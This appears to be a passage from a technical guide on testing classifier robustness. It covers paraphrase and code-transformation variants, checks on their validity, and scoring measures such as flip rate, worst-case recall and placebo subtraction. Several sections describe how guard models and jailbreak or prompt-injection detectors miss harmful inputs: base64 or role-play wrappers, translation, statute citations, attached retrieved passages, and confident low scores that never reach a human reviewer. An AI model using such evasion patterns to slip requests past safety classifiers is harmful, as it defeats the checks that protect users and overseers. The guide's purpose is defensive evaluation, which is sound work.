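Label-changing pairs are especially useful for guard models because harmful and harmless requests share much of their vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from Astroware AI whose training data include what its developers call "paired counterfactuals". They divided unsafe requests into narrow subcategories and gave each subcategory a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same wording but a legitimate purpose. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour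 pattern", and the harmless side covers fire investigation and forensic analysis. A guard that reacts only to the word "accelerant" will misclassify one side of the pair.

They also put the same wrappers, such as role-play, code blocks and base64, around both harmful and harmless requests, so the wrapper alone doesn't predict the label. For an early version, the developers had translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. Akhi's 24 encoded attacks had a similar effect for the same reason.

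These pairs are looser than those in a contrast set. The harmless prompt in each pair refers to real statutes, cases or agencies and takes one of nine approved angles, such as history, journalism or law enforcement. This makes the prompts more realistic, but the two prompts then differ in more than purpose. If statutes appear mostly in harmless prompts, citing one in a harmful request could get it past the guard. A tester could check this by adding the same citation to harmful requests and counting how many the guard misses.

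*HaloGuard 1.0* uses the pairs mainly for training. If the harmful half of a pair is in the training set and the harmless half is in the test set, the guard may do well or badly because it recognises the topic. The developers therefore keep each prompt, its counterpart, and all their translations and variants in the same set. A random split would separate related prompts, and an ordinary search for duplicates wouldn't connect them because they are different strings.

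### A complete specification

Suppose a shop wants to sort customer messages by whether they ask for a refund. The table fully specifies the tests for the classifier. The first eight rows are the transformation set, and the last four are edits that should change the label.

| Transformation | Precondition | Correct label afterwards | Reason for inclusion | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Word has at least five letters and isn't a name or code | Same | Customers mistype | Result isn't another dictionary word |
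| Change the message to lower case | No case-sensitive codes | Same | Common in messages from phones | Texts match if case is ignored |
| Replace one product with another | Message names exactly one product | Same | Written rule: the product doesn't matter | Shop sells both products |
| Add a greeting and sign-off | Message has neither | Same | Emails have them and chats often don't | Original text is intact |
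| Add a quoted reply from the shop below the message | Quoted reply doesn't mention refunds | Same | Format of incoming email | Deleting the quotation restores the seed |
| Reword the request, as in "I'd like my money back" | Message asks for a refund | Same | Logs contain many phrasings | Two readers label it without seeing the seed |
| Translate into Spanish | Message is in English | Same | Shop is about to open in Spain | Bilingual reader labels it |
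| Add a sentence on another subject | New sentence makes no request | Same | Logs contain rambling messages | Sentence comes from an approved list |
| Negate the request | Message asks for a refund once | No refund request | Negation is a required capability | Reader labels it |
| Change "refund" to "replacement" | Message asks for a refund once, using that word | No refund request | Written rule: replacements go to another team | No other mention of money back |
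| Turn the request into thanks for a past refund | Message asks for a refund once | No refund request | Order of events is a required capability | Reader labels it |
| Add "Please refund me" | Message makes no request and doesn't mention refunds | Refund request | Tests the change in the other direction | Sentence is outside any quotation |

A classifier that labels every message a refund request would pass the first eight rows and fail the last four. One that only looks for the word "refund" would fail on "I'd like my money back", on negated requests and on thanks for past refunds. But it would pass the row with "replacement" and the last row, so the suite needs more than one kind of label-changing edit.

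The reasons affect how the shop should respond to a failure. If the classifier fails on Spanish and the Spanish branch is a year away, the shop can wait to fix it. If the classifier fails on lowercase text, it is probably losing refund requests already.

Some rows depend on decisions the shop may not have considered, such as whether a customer who writes "I want a replacement or my money back" counts as asking for a refund. The specification's check for other mentions of money excludes such messages from the replacement row, but the classifier will still have to label them. Writing the preconditions often reveals these gaps in the rules, and it's better to settle them before two testers label the same variant differently.

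### Combinations

A customer may combine several changes in one message, for example by writing in lower case, with a typo, above a quoted email. Pierazzi and colleagues call several transformations applied in succession a transformation sequence.

In principle, label-preserving transformations combine safely. If $x$ meets the precondition of $T_1$, and $T_1(x)$ meets the precondition of $T_2$, then

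$$h(T_2(T_1(x))) = h(T_1(x)) = h(x)$$

One transformation may break the precondition of the next. Lowercasing a script's command names and then encoding the script in base64 is fine, but lowercasing it after encoding destroys the content. The order matters, so 12 transformations give 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs rather than 66 unordered ones.

In the refund specification, 56 of the 132 pairs combine two label-preserving transformations. Another 64 combine a label-preserving transformation with a label-changing edit, so the label should change. The remaining 12 combine two label-changing edits, and nine of those are impossible because the first edit breaks the second's precondition. For example, a message that no longer asks for a refund has no request to negate. Translation should generally come last, since most other rows assume English text.

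The equation also requires each transformation to preserve the label exactly, and many only do so approximately. If each step changes the correct label in at most 2% of cases, including cases where earlier steps have already altered the text, five steps can change it in up to 10%. Small shifts can also add up without any single step being clearly wrong. Replacing "superb" with "great", "great" with "good", "good" with "fine" and "fine" with "acceptable" turns strong praise into lukewarm approval. A checker who compares each version only with the previous one might approve every step, so someone also needs to compare the final variant with the original seed.

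A transformation meant to change one property of a text can also change another. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that language models tend to translate terse, slangy requests into polished, formal prose. If a guard changes its label after translation, the cause may be the language or the formality. To keep the tone constant, the paper has the translating model name the original's tone before translating and then preserve it.

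The number of variants needed to test all the combinations grows quickly. With 100 seeds for each of two labels, 132 pairs need up to 26,400 variants, and the Hoeffding margin for each pair and label is still about 14 points. There are 1,320 sequences of three different transformations. *HaloGuard 1.0* crosses attack patterns, surface changes and framings in a grid for each subcategory, so that its developers can see which cells have too few examples and generate more. However, even a full grid covers only the transformations that were listed.

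Some combinations are still worth testing, because a classifier can withstand two changes separately and fail on both together. A drop of 4 would make Foundation-Sec's average margin on malicious scripts negative. If their effects added up, two rewrites that each lowered the margin by 2 would change the verdict together but not separately. A developer can use the results for single transformations to choose which pairs to try, starting with the transformations that lower the margin most without changing the verdict.

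## Making variants and checking that they are valid

A table like the shop's lists the variants a suite should contain. Developers mostly produce these variants by writing rules, asking a language model for paraphrases, or copying patterns from people's real revisions. Some of the results won't match the specification.

### Rules

A deterministic rule is a small program that searches a seed for a pattern and rewrites what it finds. It always produces the same variant from the same seed and settings, so anyone can regenerate the suite. Running it on thousands of seeds takes very little compute.

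Rules are safest for making variants of structured inputs. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote agents' actions as Python calls and shell commands, then parsed each one back to check that the tool and arguments exactly matched the original. All 6,764 actions passed.

Ordinary code is harder, because whether a rewrite is safe can depend on code elsewhere in the project. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 rules for rewriting whole code repositories and describes several ways a rewrite can change a program's behavior. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is harmless if they are numbers but not if they are pieces of text, because the plus sign then joins them in order. A rule that inserts a call to Python's built-in function `next` can break a project that has defined its own function with that name.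 Even an unused variable can affect a program that inspects its own variables while it runs. Each of these problems is rare, but one variant can contain thousands of rewrites, so Mahmud and colleagues made every rule check a list of conditions first.

Published rules often lack adequate checks. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 supposedly meaning-preserving rules from four publications to C and C++ functions, inspected up to 20 results for each, and found that 23 rules had changed what the code did. One rule moved the declaration of a loop counter into the first loop that used it, which left a second loop referring to a variable that no longer existed. The other 16 rules may also be unsound, because a rule that breaks 14% of functions still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 inspections without an error.

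The other weakness of rules is limited variety, since they only make changes that somebody thought of and programmed. Hort and colleagues counted 94 different rules across 28 publications, but 25 of the publications renamed variables, and many of the other rules appeared only once.

A language model can write the transformation rules. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) had a model propose new transformations for Python code. They showed it the earlier proposals each time, because plain prompting gave too little variety. The model then wrote several programs to carry out each proposal, and the researchers tried these on 1,000 test programs with unit tests. The 20 new transformations they list worked on between 11 and 840 of the 1,000 test programs.

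For each transformation, Hooda and colleagues kept the candidate program that best combined passing the unit tests with disturbing a clone detector, a classifier that decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it also favors rewrites that break the code in ways the tests miss, because those rewrites will probably disturb the detector a lot.

### Paraphrases from a language model

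To paraphrase a seed, a developer asks a language model for one or more rewordings. The model can change tone and sentence structure in ways that would be very hard to program as rules. The prompt can be simple. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a two-sentence prompt asking for five paraphrases with the same meaning.

When a request is open-ended, the developer doesn't know what kinds of changes the variants contain. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead asked for one type of change at a time: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, or African American English. On a test of social bias, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.12% across all five types together. But it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, and these two effects mostly cancelled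 out in the average.

Models don't always make the requested change. When asked to switch between active and passive voice, they sometimes left the voice unchanged, added synonyms or dropped part of the content.

A paraphrase can also be too close to the seed to test anything. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded candidates that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence whenever no candidate passed their filters. This keeps the dataset complete, but an unchanged sentence can't cause a flip, so including these sentences makes the flip rate too low.

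Refusals when making variants are a bigger problem for guard models than for most classifiers. The model in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* refused only 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit content. But half the seeds for a guard model may be harmful requests, and the worst of them are the most likely to be refused or quietly toned down.

### Patterns mined from real revisions

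Revision histories contain changes that people made for their own reasons, including many that a tester wouldn't think of. Park and colleagues, for example, used professionally edited documents. Code offers far more material because developers save each set of changes as a commit, usually with a short description.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) started from the observation that an AI agent looking for security vulnerabilities could find one in one version of a software project and miss it in the next, although it was still there. In the networking library Mongoose, two such versions differed only in that a developer had moved a few lines into a separate helper function.

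They then collected common changes of this kind:

1. From a public collection of 702,062 commits, they selected those in C and C++ and removed duplicates and commits with fewer than ten changed lines, which left 2,047.
2. A language model described up to three changes in each commit in general terms, such as moving duplicated cleanup code into a helper function, without mentioning names from the project.
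3. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions. The researchers merged overlapping groups and removed superficial edits such as renaming a variable, which left 48 transformations.
4. They kept the 21 most frequent, which cover 84% of the commits. These include replacing a chain of branches with a lookup table, checking a function's return value, and moving a repeated calculation out of a loop.
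5. A coding agent applied each transformation to the projects under test, guided by a short instruction and a before-and-after example.

To check a variant, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the project and ran its test suite. They also fuzzed the original for 48 hours, feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and replayed those inputs on the variant to see whether the outputs matched. Finally, they checked whether the vulnerability was still present by replaying an input known to trigger it. If a check failed, the coding agent received the error messages and tried again.

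The agents under test had to read the source code, without running it, and write an input that would trigger the vulnerability. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. Earlier studies commonly used the six synthetic changes: removing comments, reformatting, renaming, turning if-else statements into switch statements, inserting dead code, and turning loops into recursion.

| Code | GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | Average of nine agents |
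|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% | 32.8% |
| Six synthetic changes | 45.0% | 26.9% |
| 21 mined changes | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The mined changes did more damage on average than the synthetic ones, but the two groups overlap. Renaming alone brought GPT-5.6 Sol down to 30.0%, which is lower than its score on most of the mined changes, where scores ranged from about 25% to 55%. The groups differed more clearly when the agent could rewrite the code before searching it and knew which transformation had been applied. It then regained 25.9 points on the synthetic changes but only 3.5 on the mined ones.

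The study seems to have used only about ten tasks, with three attempts each (63.3% is 19 out of 30). The researchers had also chosen tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex could solve in their original form, which gives the original an advantage over any rewrite. This selection doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because the same agent's score also fell from 66.7% to 36.6% on eight further tasks chosen at random.

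Some variants were also not strictly equivalent to the original code. Zhu and colleagues inspected 63 by hand and found that five had changed how the code handles a missing value. In one, a missing name that used to crash the program now produced a sensible default. They still counted these five as equivalent because the changes didn't affect the vulnerability they were studying. But if a classifier labels functions as buggy or sound, such an edit might change the correct label. Developers often revise code to fix it, so some mined patterns will remove bugs.

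The study tested agents, which work in many steps and can waste a whole attempt on one false lead, so the 27-point drop doesn't predict how far performance would fall for a classifier that gives a single verdict. The result still casts doubt on transformation sets written from memory. A code classifier could handle all six synthetic changes correctly and still fail when a developer reorganises a few functions, as often happens in maintained software. One remedy is to read a few hundred real revisions from the source that will supply the classifier's inputs and look for kinds of change missing from the set.

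### Ranking the checks

Some checks provide much stronger evidence than others. The table puts the strongest first.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing back to the original object | Variant contains the same data | Whether the receiving system handles both forms alike |
| Running tests, fuzzing and replay | Same behaviour on every input tried | All other inputs |
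| Human raters | People give the variant the expected label | Details that raters overlook or disagree about |
| Automated judges | A model's score is above some threshold | The model's own errors |
| Compiling | Variant is a valid program | Whether it does what the seed did |

Compiling is the weakest check because it doesn't compare the variant with the seed. It is still worth doing first, since it's quick and removes obvious failures.

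Tests are needed because, as Pierazzi and colleagues recognised, no program can decide in every case whether two others behave the same way. To see why, suppose that some tool could, and take any program $P$ and input $x$. Write a program $A$ that runs $P$ on $x$, throws away the output and then prints "done", and a program $B$ that just prints "done". $A$ and $B$ behave the same exactly when $P$ eventually stops. The tool could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. (Hooda and colleagues cite a more general theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953.)

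This rules out a method that works for every pair, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular pair or rule is valid. For example, a developer can prove that renaming a local variable doesn't change what the program does, under suitable conditions. For an arbitrary rewrite by a coding agent, the developer usually has to rely on tests.

Fuzzing can miss a difference between a variant and its seed. If the two behave differently on a share $p$ of the inputs that a fuzzer generates, and the inputs are independent, the chance that $n$ inputs all miss the difference is $(1-p)^n$. After a million matching outputs, $p$ is very unlikely to exceed 3 in a million. But a difference that depends on one particular eight-character password is far rarer than that, and someone who knows the password can trigger it every time. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their rules wherever possible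 in three projects, and all of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same outcomes as before, which they describe as "evidence rather than proof".

A weaker check can also catch what a stronger one misses. A person reading the code noticed the five changes in the handling of missing values, which 48 hours of fuzzing had apparently not detected.

Paraphrases can't be checked by running them, so most developers use an automated judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), for example, describes using a language model to filter paraphrases for guard models. Faghih and colleagues kept only pairs of questions that passed two automated checks. A language model checked that both questions asked for the same information, and a smaller model trained to recognise implication checked that each implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, agreement that the questions asked the same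 thing was between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

Other filters did worse. Chataigner and colleagues compared theirs with human annotations of 4,452 paraphrases. Of the paraphrases the filter accepted, people also accepted 92.6% of those in formal style, 66.6% of those with synonyms, and 42.6% of those that switched between active and passive voice. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often approve paraphrases so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. It therefore makes sense to measure a judge's errors separately for each transformation, on a human-labelled sample.

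People also disagree when they check variants. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, it was between 0.76 and 0.92 for prepositions but only about 0.2 for synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, which may not affect its label. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 on a narrower question, whether two prompts required the same task. For a classifier, the most direct check is to have people label the variant without seeing the seed, as in the refund specification, and compare their label with the seed's.

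### Invalid variants and inflated failure rates

If many variants are invalid, much of the evidence that classifiers are fragile may instead be evidence of bad test data. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made this case against four well-known attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Each attack replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. One of them, TextFooler, succeeded against a fine-tuned BERT on 85% of news articles and 90% of reviews.

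The researchers showed crowd workers individual replacements in context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and the other three attacks did worse. Since an attack usually replaces several words, they estimated the share of successful attacks in which every replacement was acceptable:

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,r^i$$

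Here $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that replace $i$ words, and $r$ is the share of replacements that raters accepted. With $r$ = 0.24, an attack that replaces three words has a 1.4% chance of preserving meaning. The estimated share of successful attacks that preserved meaning ranged from about 1% for the weakest method to about 4% for TextFooler.

The formula wrongly treats replacements as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes the attacks look better than they are. A more important limitation is that they asked about meaning rather than the label, and the label often stays the same when the meaning changes.

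Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, directly measured how often five attacks changed the correct label. Hauser's team had also examined three of these attacks. On news topics, the rate was 11% to 32%. On MNLI, where one word can decide whether a sentence implies another, the average was about 40% for three of the attacks and higher for a fourth. GPT-4 determined the correct labels, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%, so the lowest of these figures could be mostly GPT-4's errors. Even so, the results suggest that, at least for news topics, far fewer attacks are invalid when judged by whether they preserve the label rather than the meaning, though they also show that label preservation can't be assumed.

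Attacks of this kind are especially prone to the problem because they keep searching until the prediction changes. Suppose the classifier is perfect and each candidate replacement independently has a 2% chance of changing the correct label. Testing one variant per seed would change the prediction on 2% of seeds. An attack that tries up to 50 candidates per seed would succeed on $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of seeds. A developer can avoid this by choosing the variants before running the classifier, or by checking every successful variant by hand.

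Fixing the variants in advance doesn't help if too many of them are wrong to begin with. Take a task with two labels and a classifier that is right on every seed. Let $v$ be the share of variants whose correct label has secretly changed, and $e$ the classifier's error rate on variants of both kinds. The flip rate is

$$f = (1-v)\,e + v\,(1-e)$$

If 10% of the variants change the correct label, a perfect classifier has a flip rate of 10%, and a classifier with 5% error has a flip rate of 14%. A classifier that always gives a variant the same label as its original has a flip rate of zero, so it looks like the best of the three.

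Ten percent is a plausible assumption. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare paraphrased chains of reasoning with the originals. The model judged 98% of the paraphrases equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic.

If $v$ is known, the developer can solve the equation for $e$. But a developer who checks 100 variants and finds ten bad ones knows only that $v$ is probably between 4% and 16%. With a measured flip rate of 14%, the classifier's error could be anywhere from zero to about 11%, so removing the bad variants is much better than correcting for them afterwards.

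None of this shows that fine-tuned classifiers are robust. Gupta and colleagues also ran Ribeiro's CheckList tests on 19 fine-tuned models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. All of the models were more than 89% accurate on the standard test set, but they exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the CheckList tests, and none exceeded 60% on a group of seven tests. The tests use simple examples with labels that are easy to verify, so bad variants probably don't explain the low scores.

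They also found that in 14 of 101 common pairings of training data with test data from a different source, at least one fine-tuned model was over 90% accurate on its own test set and scored at most 3 percentage points lower on the other. A good result on one of those pairings is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### What to record

An outsider can only judge a flip rate by examining the variants behind it. For each variant, the developer should keep:

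- The exact text of the seed and the variant, including spaces and invisible characters.
- The transformation, the version of the code that applied it, its settings, and the places it changed. For a paraphrase, this means the model's name and version, the full prompt and the sampling settings. For a mined pattern, it includes the revisions it came from.
- The precondition and how the developer confirmed that the seed met it.
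- The correct label before and after, with the written rule or the person responsible for each.
- The result of every check, with the judge's score and threshold or each rater's separate answer, not just "passed".
- Whether anyone had seen the classifier's output before choosing or approving the variant.

With individual scores and answers, a critic can apply a stricter threshold and recompute the flip rate without rebuilding the suite. In *BERT is Robust!*, for example, the estimated share of valid attacks depends on the minimum rating the reader requires.

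The developer should also keep the candidates that failed, the reason for each failure, and a record of any seeds that a language model refused to paraphrase. If the model refused the 30 most harmful of 200 seeds, the flip rate on the other 170 applies to a milder set of requests than the developer meant to test.

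## Scoring the results

After checking the variants, the developer runs the classifier on every seed and variant and computes a few summary scores. The same results can look good or bad depending on the formula, so it's worth reporting several scores.

### Four measures

Take $n$ seeds $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and suppose each seed has $k$ variants $x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik}$ with the same correct label. Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

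The flip rate is the share of variants that get a different label from their seed:

$$F = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) \neq f(x_i)]$$

Average accuracy over variants compares each variant's label with the correct one instead:

$$A = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) = y_i]$$

Worst-case accuracy counts a seed only if the classifier gets the original and every variant right:

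$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\prod_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij})=y_i]$$

The fourth measure covers only harmful (or otherwise positive) inputs. Let $C$ be the set of harmful seeds that the classifier catches in their original form. The miss rate among them is

$$M = \frac{1}{|C|\,k}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij})\neq y_i]$$

Suppose a suite has 100 harmful seeds and three transformations, and the classifier catches 95 of the seeds. It misses 5 of these 95 after the first transformation, 10 after the second and 12 after the third. It misses some seeds in more than one form, so the 27 misses involve only 20 distinct seeds. It also catches 4 of the 15 variants of the five seeds it originally missed, one each from the first and second transformations and two from the third.

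All the inputs are harmful, so accuracy here is the same as recall, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on seeds | 95/100 | 95.0% |
| Recall on variants of the caught seeds | 258/285 | 90.5% |
| Miss rate on the same variants ($M$) | 27/285 | 9.5% |
| Average recall over all variants ($A$) | 262/300 | 87.3% |
| Flip rate ($F$) | 31/300 | 10.3% |
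| Worst-case recall ($W$) | 75/100 | 75.0% |

The averages don't show whether the misses fall on the same seeds. The 27 misses could involve as few as 12 seeds or as many as 27, so worst-case recall could be anywhere from 68% to 83%.

The right score depends on whether senders can try more than one form of a request. If each request arrives once, in whatever form its sender happens to use, the expected miss rate is the average of the forms' miss rates, weighted by each form's share of the traffic. If senders can try the original and all three rewrites, 25 of the 100 requests get through in at least one form.

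Worst-case recall doesn't show which transformations caused the failures, and it counts a seed that fails in one form the same as a seed that fails in all of them. The developer therefore also needs separate results for each transformation, especially when preconditions limit some transformations to a few seeds, because a seed with one variant has fewer chances to fail than a seed with ten.

### Flips that correct errors

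Four of the 31 flips in the example corrected an error. For any one transformation, the change in accuracy equals the share of seeds whose predictions go from wrong to right minus the share whose predictions go from right to wrong, so a classifier can flip on 10% of the variants and still have the same accuracy.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) count verdicts that flip from right to wrong separately from those that flip from wrong to right. They tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages like those a search system might attach. On average, the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts, and 72% of those flips were from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4, 24% of verdicts flipped, about 90% of them from right to wrong, which implies that recall fell by about 19 points.

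A binomial test can show whether losses outnumber corrections by more than chance would explain. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether a text is biased, uses the flip rate only to measure stability, and uses a binomial test to check whether flips are more common in one direction than the other. In the example, the first transformation caused five losses and one correction. If losses and corrections were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The third transformation caused 12 losses and two corrections, and a split at least that uneven would occur 1.3% of the time.

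One of the training methods in *Guarding the Meaning* greatly reduced flips but also reduced accuracy, apparently because it pushed most scores toward "safe".

### Seeds that the tester leaves out

Fetterman used only seed scripts that the model had already caught. If the model misses a script before it is rewritten, testing the rewritten version can't show whether the rewrite would cause a miss. However, leaving such scripts out removes the hardest inputs from the results.

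In the example, scoring only the seeds the model classified correctly removes just five seeds and raises recall on the variants from 87.3% to 90.5%. With a weaker model, this filter can remove most of the data. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) measured how often paraphrasing a factual question turns a language model's right answer into a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 247 of the original questions (31%) correctly, so the failure rates for those questions don't cover the other 69%.

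Filtering also makes the drop look larger. Recall on the filtered seeds is 100% by construction, so random changes in the verdicts can only lower it. In the example, recall falls by 9.5 points on the filtered seeds and by 7.7 points on all seeds.

A tester who discards invalid variants has to discard the same seeds from the baseline. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares language models with doctors on medical triage, keeps only the cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict on the original and the rewritten version. It then recomputes the models' accuracy on the originals of those cases. Otherwise, part of the difference in accuracy would come from comparing different sets of patients.

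### More variants, more failures

If each variant of a seed flips independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ variants flips is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each variant independently has a 5% chance of flipping the label, the chance of at least one flip among 15 variants is 54%. *Guarding the Meaning* counts a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label. That kind of flip rate means little unless the reader knows how many paraphrases there were, and the same is true of worst-case accuracy.

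The figure usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the same seeds tend to fail repeatedly. In *Hallucination-R1*, a single paraphrase broke 39% of the answers Llama had initially got right, and at least one of five paraphrases broke 76%. If failures were independent, the second figure would have been 92%.

To compare suites of different sizes, a developer can estimate what the larger one would have shown with fewer variants. If $m$ of a seed's 15 variants flip, the chance that a random five of them include at least one flip is

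$$1-\binom{15-m}{5}\bigg/\binom{15}{5}$$

For a seed with one flip this is a third. Averaging over all the seeds gives the figure for five variants.

Adding variants can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. For this reason, Faghih and colleagues describe the inconsistency they measured with a finite set of paraphrases as a lower bound. Even if a classifier passes a fixed suite, an adversary who searches for failures may still find many.

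### Subtracting a placebo

Some classifiers change their verdict after almost any edit, or even when they get the same input twice. To measure this, a tester runs a placebo, a trivial edit that should make no difference, and subtracts its flip rate from the flip rate of the transformation on the same seeds:

$$F_{\text{adjusted}} = F_T - F_{\text{placebo}}$$

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a trailing space as one placebo, which alone flipped between 0% and 5.2% of verdicts, depending on the guard and the dataset. Their Python and shell versions also required an extra entry in the agent's list of tools, so for these they used a second placebo that added such an entry and left the action unchanged. A placebo should include every incidental change that comes with the transformation.

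Leaving out the placebo can lead to a false finding. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias. They also re-examined a published study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they compared the study's edits with paraphrases that changed the same share of words, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

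The right placebo depends on the claim being tested. Yang and colleagues could use paraphrases because they wanted to know whether gender matters more than wording. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) similarly uses neutral swaps, such as "said" for "stated", as placebos when testing whether the framing of an event affects a model's verdict. A developer who wants to know whether wording matters at all needs a weaker placebo, such as a trailing space or a second run on the same input.

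Subtracting the noise rate from the observed flip rate gives only an approximation of the transformation's effect. Suppose noise flips a share $a$ of the verdicts and the transformation independently flips a share $b$. With two labels, two flips cancel, so the observed rate is $a+b-2ab$, and subtracting $a$ leaves $b(1-2a)$. This is close to $b$ when $a$ = 3%, but 28% too low when $a$ = 14%.

The report should also include the raw rate, because a misrouted complaint affects the customer in the same way whether a paraphrase or a stray space caused it.

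Flip rates also miss changes that don't cross the threshold. A rewrite that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the predicted label unchanged, but a second rewrite may then flip it. Yang and colleagues found that tests based on each item's probabilities detected effects far more reliably than tests based on flip rates, so it makes sense to keep the scores as well as the predicted labels.

### Misses and false positives at a fixed threshold

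A transformation can push the scores of harmful and harmless inputs in the same direction. If it lowers the miss rate by 10 points and raises the false-positive rate by 10, accuracy on a suite with equal numbers of both doesn't change at all. The developer should therefore report the two error rates separately. For a score $s$ and a threshold $t$, they are

$$\text{miss rate} = P(s(T(x)) < t \mid x \text{ harmful}), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = P(s(T(x)) \ge t \mid x \text{ harmless})$$

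The developer has to fix the threshold $t$ before running the variants. If the developer chose the best threshold for each transformation afterwards, the scores would describe a system that nobody can deploy, because the sender's transformation isn't known in deployment.

A common method is to set $t$ so that a chosen share of harmless inputs, such as 1% or 5%, scores above it. The threshold depends heavily on which harmless inputs the developer uses. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions. The detector they studied most closely wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model it monitored. Developers should therefore set the threshold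 on harmless inputs like those in deployment and report the classifier's actual false-positive rate.

Reporting the AUC (also called AUROC) avoids choosing a threshold, but the AUC can be high even when a detector catches almost no attacks. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real prompts, the same detector caught only 0.2% of one family of attacks against Llama-3, despite an AUC of 0.918 on that family. Suppose, for example, that every attack scores higher than 91.8% of harmless prompts and lower than the remaining 8.2%. The AUC is 0.918, but a threshold that lets 5% of harmless prompts score above it catches no attacks.

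The results for Llama-2 nearly followed this pattern, with detection of the same family rising from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. At an intended false-positive rate of 1%, no detector that reads a model's internal state caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although the highest average AUC was 0.962. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each family at a stated low false-positive rate, and this recommendation also applies to transformations.

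### Confident misses

A score well below the threshold looks like strong evidence that an input is safe. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether it is. Biswas set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts and kept them fixed for other kinds of input, including documents with hidden instructions. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas also measured the severity of the misses. If $p_i$ is the detector's estimated probability that input $i$ is an attack, and $Q$ is the set of missed attacks, then

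$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}(1-p_i)$$

Severity ($S$) was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. These values are high partly because a missed attack scores below the threshold $t$, so $S$ must exceed $1-t$, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. Biswas acknowledges this floor and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was about 0.001 to 0.007, often far below the threshold. Developers who report severity should always give the threshold too.

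This matters for systems that send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. An attack with a score of 0.002 doesn't look uncertain, so it never reaches the reviewer.

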